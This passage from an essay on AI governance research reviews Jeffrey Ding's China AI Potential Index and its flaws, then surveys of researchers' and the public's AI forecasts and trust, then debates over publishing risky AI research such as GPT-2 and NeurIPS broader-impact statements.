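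Chinese researchers had little contact with Western ones, though. Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, was the only one of more than 150 people at the Asilomar conference who worked at a Chinese institution, and he was skeptical of worries about advanced AI. Ding later told Wiblin and Harris that censorship kept some subjects out of the discussion, including the use of facial recognition against ethnic minorities. A few texts and events refute the claim that nobody was talking about the subject, but they don't show whether the talk influenced anyone building AI.

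### The AI Potential Index

To test the remaining belief, that China was winning the race, Ding built the AI Potential Index, which estimated each country's share of world AI capability. A country with a score of 100 would completely control the technology. He chose one to three measures for each driver, expressed each measure as a percentage of the world total, and averaged the percentages.

| Driver | Measures | China (%) | United States (%) |
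|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of FPGAs (reprogrammable chips) | 4; 7.6 | 50; 42.4 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading AI conference | 13.1; 20.5 | 26.2; 48.4 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies; investment in 2012–2016; startup funding in 2017 | 23; 6.6; 48 | 42; 43.4; 38 |

China's hardware score, for example, is (4 + 7.6) / 2 = 5.8, and the American one is (50 + 42.4) / 2 = 46.2. The index is the average of the four driver scores:

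China: (5.8 + 20 + 16.8 + 25.9) / 4 ≈ 17

United States: (46.2 + 5.5 + 37.3 + 41.1) / 4 ≈ 33

On this measure China had about half of America's capability and led only in data. Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of Baidu, thought data mattered so much that it would outweigh everything else. Ding therefore calculated how important data would have to be for the two countries to draw level. He multiplied the data score by a factor x and divided the other three by x:

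20x + 48.5/x = 5.5x + 124.6/x

This simplifies to 14.5x = 76.1/x, so x² is about 5.25 and x is about 2.29. Because the data score is multiplied by x and the others are divided by x, data has to weigh x² times as much as each other driver, or about 5.2 times. Ding reports "over four times", apparently because he rounded 2.29 down to 2 before combining the two changes. His statement is true, but it makes Lu's position look slightly easier to defend than it was.

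### How well the index holds up

The data score is the weakest part. Ding could not find America's share of the world's data, so he used each country's share of phone users instead. These figures count subscriptions, since the American figure of 416.7 million is larger than the country's population. The two percentages also imply different world totals, 7.0 billion for China and 7.6 billion for the United States, although correcting this barely changes the result. Data helps China more than any other measure does. Without it, China scores 16 and the United States 42.

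The index's hardware measures also have problems. The figures for FPGA funding come from just two companies in each country. The index also leaves out GPUs, although Ding describes them as the best chips for training AI and notes that four of the ten leading American chipmakers specialized in them, while none of the leading Chinese ones did.

The figures also come from different years, and the industry was changing quickly. China's share of world funding for AI startups rose from 11.3% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. Without the 2017 figure, China's index score falls to about 14, while America's stays near 33. Ding used an estimate of earlier investment that gave Chinese companies $2.6 billion and American ones $17.2 billion, but he also cites another that gave them $9.6 billion and $14.8 billion respectively. Using the second estimate raises China's score to about 19 and leaves America's near 33.

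China therefore remains second even after some fairly large changes to the data. The Center for Data Innovation also ranked the United States first and China second in a separate comparison that used six kinds of measures. Adjusting for the size of each labor force widened the American lead and dropped China behind the European Union.

The method of combining the scores is harder to defend. It assumes that the drivers matter equally, but a survey of AI experts that Ding cites found no agreement on which mattered most. Averaging also assumes that a country can make up for a lack of chips with more data. Dafoe's bottleneck model, in which the scarcest input limits progress, assumes the opposite. Applied to these scores, it would give China 5.8 and the United States 5.5, with a shortage of phones limiting the American score. This result is absurd, but mostly because of the phone data. A country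 with plenty of data and almost no chips would struggle to build advanced AI, as the bottleneck model predicts.

Ding called the index a "first-cut estimate" and told readers to pay more attention to relative sizes than to exact numbers. He said it could not capture data quality or the contribution of exceptional researchers. He also warned against treating the drivers as a zero-sum contest, since American chipmakers sold to China, researchers in the two countries wrote papers together, and foreign investors owned large parts of Tencent and Alibaba.

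Ding later became much more critical of the index. It had found that China had about half of America's capability, but in an October 2019 talk, which Wiblin and Harris published with their interview, he said, "I think this is not a good approximation." He also said that people at GovAI had debated whether to release the index at all. By then he thought it was a mistake to treat AI as one thing. He pointed out that the number of phone users in a country is no help in predicting who will lead in self-driving cars.

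### Translation and testimony

GovAI's summary page, *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, lists coverage of the report in MIT Technology Review, Bloomberg and the South China Morning Post. Policy analysts also used Ding's translations. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, a report for a Washington think tank, Allen (2019) thanked Ding and several other translators for their "extremely valuable" work. Ding's report reached people who advised governments, but none of this shows that it changed a government's policy.

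Ding regularly translated Chinese writing on AI into English for his newsletter, ChinAI. He had published 48 issues by April 2019, when The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019) summarized the lessons he drew from them. He observed that most Chinese researchers can read English and that major Western research is translated into Chinese almost immediately, while much less Chinese work is translated into English. He also thought that Westerners overestimated China's abilities. The newsletter had more than 12,000 subscribers by early 2023, according to USCC's *Jeffrey Ding Bio* (2023), and Ding's *ChinAI Newsletter* reached issue 361 in mid-2026. The newsletter may have been more useful than the index, because readers can check a translation against the original and use it for questions the translator never considered.

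The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, asked Ding to assess China's AI capabilities for a hearing in June 2019, which gave him a second try at the problem. As he explained in the talk, this time he divided AI into layers instead of producing a single score. The layers were the basic software that developers build on, the algorithms that companies license, and finished products such as smart speakers. A country could lead in one layer and trail in another. For instance, American companies had developed 66% of the basic open-source software, while Chinese companies had an obvious advantage in processing the Chinese language.

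Ding thought "China" was too broad a category as well. His example was a vote on a technical standard for 5G mobile networks, in which the Chinese company Lenovo backed the American company Qualcomm. When the vote leaked, Lenovo had to apologize publicly. He admitted his own report's title had the same fault, but said he needed a "sexy title" to get people to read it.

### Inventing a technology and spreading it

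Ding's later work raises a bigger objection to the index, which doesn't measure how many businesses use AI. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that countries gain the most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through the whole economy. Such a technology keeps improving, has many uses, and depends on further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Electricity is the usual example, since factories had to reorganize before they could benefit much from it.

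Ding's main historical case is the United States between 1870 and 1914. He thinks America pulled ahead because it was better at spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across ordinary manufacturing. Many other accounts of the period concentrate on new industries such as chemicals and electricity, in which Germany was strong.

Ding applies this argument to AI in *China's AI Implementation Gap*. Many businesses get AI through the cloud, and American firms' average cloud computing adoption rate was over 85% in 2018, more than double the Chinese rate. China ranked 83rd on an international index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States. It also had too few people with AI skills and weaker links between universities and industry. Ding criticizes a US government commission for judging China's progress by research papers and startup investment,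 though he used similar measures himself in 2018.

Much of this evidence concerns older technology and predates ChatGPT. It shows that Chinese businesses were slow to adopt cloud computing and industrial software, which makes slow adoption of AI more likely but doesn't prove it. Ding also says that slow adoption is not unique to China, citing a 2024 survey in which only 7% of American respondents used ChatGPT every day.

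### The comparison in 2026

Hardware was China's lowest score in 2018, and chips are still its main weakness. *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by the German China-research institute MERICS, found that Chinese AI chips could not match the quality of American designs. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinese developers working around their limited computing power. The China AI Dispatch newsletter *The Inversion* reports that China's chip exports doubled in a year to $31.09 billion in April 2026, but that total covers all integrated circuits, so it is poor evidence about advanced AI chips.

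Chinese and American models are much closer than one might expect from the 2018 scores. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are only some months behind the best publicly available American ones. The index could still be right, because it estimated shares of the world's resources rather than how far one country's models trail another's. A country with far fewer chips can concentrate them on a few excellent models, or learn from what others have published, and still be unable to run those models for as many customers.

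The disagreement now is over how much a small gap matters. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American AI company Anthropic, argues that the United States and its allies have only a limited time to secure their lead over authoritarian governments. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* explains that Anthropic sees access to advanced chips as the critical bottleneck and wants to protect America's advantage.

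In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Ding (2026) compares the company's confidence to religious faith. He says he has heard since 2017 that human-level AI is two years away. Even if it arrives soon, he expects armies and businesses to need many years to reorganize around it, as they did with electricity. If he is right, the case for restricting China's access to chips now seems weaker, because doing so encourages China to develop its own before AI has its largest effects. Ding also doubts that AI will help cyberattackers more than defenders, and cites Garfinkel and Dafoe's paper on how that balance changes with scale.

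A reader who had learned a lot from Ding's book objected that he was too quick to dismiss the possibility of AI improving itself rapidly. This is a serious problem for an argument from history, because AI can do some of the work of its own adoption, unlike electric motors, which could not help redesign factories. Ding does consider the possibility, citing an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers had AI write all the code for a product. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop", and they had to change how the team worked. He reasonably expects adapting a whole economy to be harder, but the experiment was an early attempt, and later systems may need less supervision.

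Recent figures on Chinese AI adoption also challenge his argument. According to China AI Dispatch's *The Price War Is Over*, the share of Chinese industrial companies using AI rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025. The newsletter got these figures from a market research firm through China's planning ministry. The government wants adoption to rise, and Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* describes a State Council directive intended to spread AI through the economy.

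But a fivefold increase in one year may depend heavily on what counts as using AI. Ding reports in *China's Compute Year in Review* that "all-in-one machines", which businesses bought with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek already installed, were briefly popular. Some buyers mainly wanted the publicity, and many companies gave up when they found they lacked the skills to maintain the system. A survey could count such a company as an adopter even if its machine sat unused.

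## Surveys of opinion and work on publishing AI research

Members of the group also surveyed people about what they expected from AI and whom they trusted to develop it. The surveys began in May 2016, when a team including Dafoe and Baobao Zhang emailed 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of them, or 21%, replied.

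### When machines will outperform people

The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Each researcher gave three dates, each paired with a probability. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance of this happening within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061).

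A smaller group of researchers was asked about occupations instead of tasks, and gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every job within 122 years. The later date makes little sense, since a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. The answers about single jobs have the same problem. Researchers who had studied in North America gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task within 74 years, but thought automating the job of an AI researcher would take about 124 years.

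Another change of wording affected the answers. Some people named the year by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% or 90%, while others gave the chance within a fixed number of years. The two versions should produce matching forecasts, but in a 2023 repeat of the survey, people who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, and people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so the team averaged them.

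Dafoe and his co-authors discussed whether to trust such forecasts. They cited a long-running study in which crude statistical extrapolation predicted events better than political experts did, and noted that AI might be even harder to predict because it depends on scientific breakthroughs. On the other hand, progress in many technologies has been surprisingly regular, and an average of many forecasts usually beats a random individual's. But averaging doesn't remove a mistake that most researchers share.

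The researchers surveyed disagreed widely about when machines would be able to do every task. Those who had studied in Asia expected this within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 74. Seniority and citation counts made no clear difference. The median researcher gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, and 48% wanted society to give more priority to reducing AI's risks.

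### How the forecasts have aged

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the 2016 results with two later rounds. The most recent, in 2023, had 2,778 respondents.

| Year of survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

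*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that a separate survey the Oxford group ran in 2019 gave a date of 2060. The date barely changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two rounds, but forecasts for 32 specific tasks became only one year earlier on average. Researchers seem to have changed their general impression of AI much more than their view of specific abilities.

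Machines still cannot do every task at the end of 2026, so nobody can yet say whether the forecasts of 2047 and 2061 are too late. But some narrower forecasts were clearly wrong. In 2016 researchers thought AI would take 43 years to routinely prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals, and by 2023 their estimate had fallen to 22. In 2023 they also expected AI to take until 2050 to solve long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. By the end of 2026 AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

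The forecasts erred in both directions. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop employee within about six years, but researchers in 2023 still considered this a future advance.

Recent forecasters have also struggled to keep up with AI progress. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, and the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of prediction, said 2028. By the end of 2026, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, although "often" is a looser standard than 80%.

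Grace and her co-authors hoped in 2017 that short-term milestones would show which experts to trust, but this may not work for the long-term question of when machines will match humans. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that in one survey about AI progress in 2025, people who expected machines to match humans by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later.

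### Whom Americans and researchers trust

In June 2018 the group surveyed the American public. The polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 adults and matched them down to a sample of 2,000 by gender, age, race and education, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*. This survey has no response rate to compare with the 21% for the survey of researchers.

In the resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) found that 41% of Americans supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. Support was 57% among college graduates and 29% among people with a high school education or less. Although 82% agreed that AI or robots need careful management, only 26% had at least a fair amount of confidence in the federal government to manage AI, compared with 41% for technology companies. People most trusted university researchers and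 the US military to develop AI, at about 50% each.

Machine learning researchers saw the military very differently. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, contacted 3,030 researchers in the autumn of 2019, and 524 of them (17%) completed at least part of the survey. These are the average trust scores, from 0 for no trust to 3 for a great deal:

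| Organization | Researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organizations | 2.12 | 1.35 |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.26 |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| US military | 0.73 | 1.56 |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The comparison is rough because the surveys asked different questions. The public rated its confidence in each organization to develop or manage AI, while the researchers imagined that the organization was already in a position to shape advanced AI. The researchers also came from many countries, although only 56, all working in the United States, rated the military. Small differences in the table may mean nothing, but the gaps for the military and the United Nations are probably too large for the difference in wording to explain.

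The public also considered reducing the risks of US-China competition over AI more important than the researchers did, rating it 2.52 on a scale from 0 to 3. The researchers rated it 1.77, by far their lowest score for any issue. Zhang and her co-authors suggest that some researchers may have thought the risk was real but doubted that governments and companies could manage it. Of the Americans asked about China's AI research, 52% rated it above average or the best in the world, and 46% of those asked about America's said the same. Ding's index, however, had put China's capability at about half of America's.

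Many of the researchers said they would act on their views. For instance, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organization took up such work. It is easier to say this in a survey than to resign, but employee opposition can influence companies. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract after about 3,000 employees signed a petition against it.

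The public's answers are harder to interpret, because many people had barely thought about AI. Most did not realize that Google Search or Netflix's recommendations used it. Respondents also rated the likelihood of 15 global disasters, each of which would seriously harm at least a tenth of the world's population. Taken literally, their average answers imply that about eight of the 15 would happen within ten years.

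In the Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of the report's online edition, Zhang and Dafoe calculate that the public saw a 50% chance that machines would be better than the typical human at almost all economically relevant tasks by 2026. This is an easier standard than the one in the 2016 researcher survey, but an earlier pilot with a different definition also produced very early dates. Current AI is much closer to the public's forecast than most researchers would have expected. However, the respondents also expected eight global disasters within a decade, so they may simply have given high probabilities to everything.

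Zhang and Dafoe called their findings "more suggestive than conclusive". The survey is fairly good evidence that Americans distrusted Facebook, a company they knew. It is weaker evidence about less familiar organizations such as the Partnership on AI, a consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups, because about one in five respondents said they did not know what to think of these organizations.

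### When to publish AI research

In the 2019 survey, 59% of researchers also agreed that institutions should hold a serious discussion of the ethics before publishing work that might do harm. But 84% thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, and 22% thought they must always share the trained model. Members of the Oxford group were already trying to work out what these discussions should consider.

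*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) was an early study of how criminals, terrorists and governments could use AI to break into computers, carry out physical attacks or manipulate politics. Its 26 authors included Dafoe, Garfinkel and Flynn, and people from OpenAI, several think tanks and a cybersecurity company. They asked researchers to take misuse seriously, suggested assessing the risks of some work before publication, and recommended learning from fields with more experience of the problem, such as computer security.

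In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a system that generated text. Fearing that people would use it to write fake news and fake reviews, the company first published a small version and held back the full model for about eight months. Critics said this was pointless, and two master's students at Brown University built their own version to show how easily an attacker could do the same. Other researchers argued that defenders needed open models to study.

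Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, noted that both OpenAI and its critics had taken their arguments from computer security. People who find a software flaw usually warn the manufacturer, wait for a fix and then publish. This often helps defenders, because a programmer can write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically, and because attackers might well have found the flaw anyway.

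Shevlane and Dafoe broke the problem into parts to ask whether AI was similar. Publication helps attackers only if they can use the research and would not have obtained it otherwise. The most capable attackers may discover it themselves, and the least capable may not know what to do with it, so those in between gain the most. Publication helps defenders under the same conditions, but they also need an effective solution and a practical way to spread it.

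AI often fails this last test because it imitates people. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive by phone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which is useful and hard to change. Software might detect the fake, but using it could mean monitoring everyone's calls and sometimes flagging real people. Attackers can also train their systems to avoid detection.

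Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in "a significant fraction of cases". They did not estimate the size of that fraction, and they left out the benefits of open science, such as letting outsiders see what AI labs are doing. Their argument is therefore a good reason not to copy the rules of computer security, but it is not enough to decide whether to publish a particular paper.

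Their answer to the claim that someone else will publish anyway was less convincing. They told researchers to ignore it and ask what they would want the whole field to do. This is a sensible way to choose a rule for everyone, but it helps much less when a lab has to decide alone, as OpenAI found when the students at Brown copied its model.

### The NeurIPS impact statements

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required all authors to include a statement of their work's "broader impact", covering both good and bad consequences for society. The official instructions were brief, and many authors had never written such a statement. Anderljung, by then doing research as well as managing projects, co-wrote an unofficial guide for them with Carolyn Ashurst, Prunkl, Shevlane, Dafoe and two machine learning researchers.

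Most of the same people then examined the rule itself in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021). They thought the rule could help researchers notice problems early, change direction and alert policymakers, but worried that authors would write shallow statements, resent the extra work or come to see ethics as a box to tick. They had some evidence for this from a British research funder that had asked nanoscientists to list the risks of their proposed projects. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society.

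Another weakness was that authors wrote their statements after finishing the research. The conference's separate ethics review had more power. Reviewers sent 13 technically strong papers to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their statements or removed problematic data.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, and about 10% of authors effectively declined to write one, usually by saying that the requirement did not apply. The share was 25% for theoretical papers, where the conference had explicitly allowed this. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use.

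Authors used more positive words than negative ones, averaging 4.6 per statement against 3.6. Ashurst and her co-authors admit that word counts are a crude measure, but a separate survey they cite also suggests limited effort. The vast majority of authors spent less than two hours on the statement, and almost half spent less than one. The rule did get people to address the subject, since 90% wrote something, but nobody showed that it changed what they chose to research.

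NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section in 2021, after one year. Its organizers said authors wanted more guidance and flexibility, and replaced the section with a checklist that included whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society. Any such discussion now counted toward the page limit, so it left less room for the rest of the paper.

Anderljung also began to study what governments could do. In *AI Policy Levers* (2021), Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, Leung, Anderljung and colleagues reviewed ten tools the US government might use to influence AI for reasons of national security. These included familiar tools such as research funding, visas and export controls, as well as powers to restrict publication directly, such as secrecy orders on patents and the "born secret" doctrine, under which some information about nuclear weapons is classified as soon as anyone produces it. The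 report listed these existing legal powers roughly in order of how likely the government was to use them. The Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense, came near the end. In October 2023 President Biden used it to make developers of the most powerful AI models report to the government.
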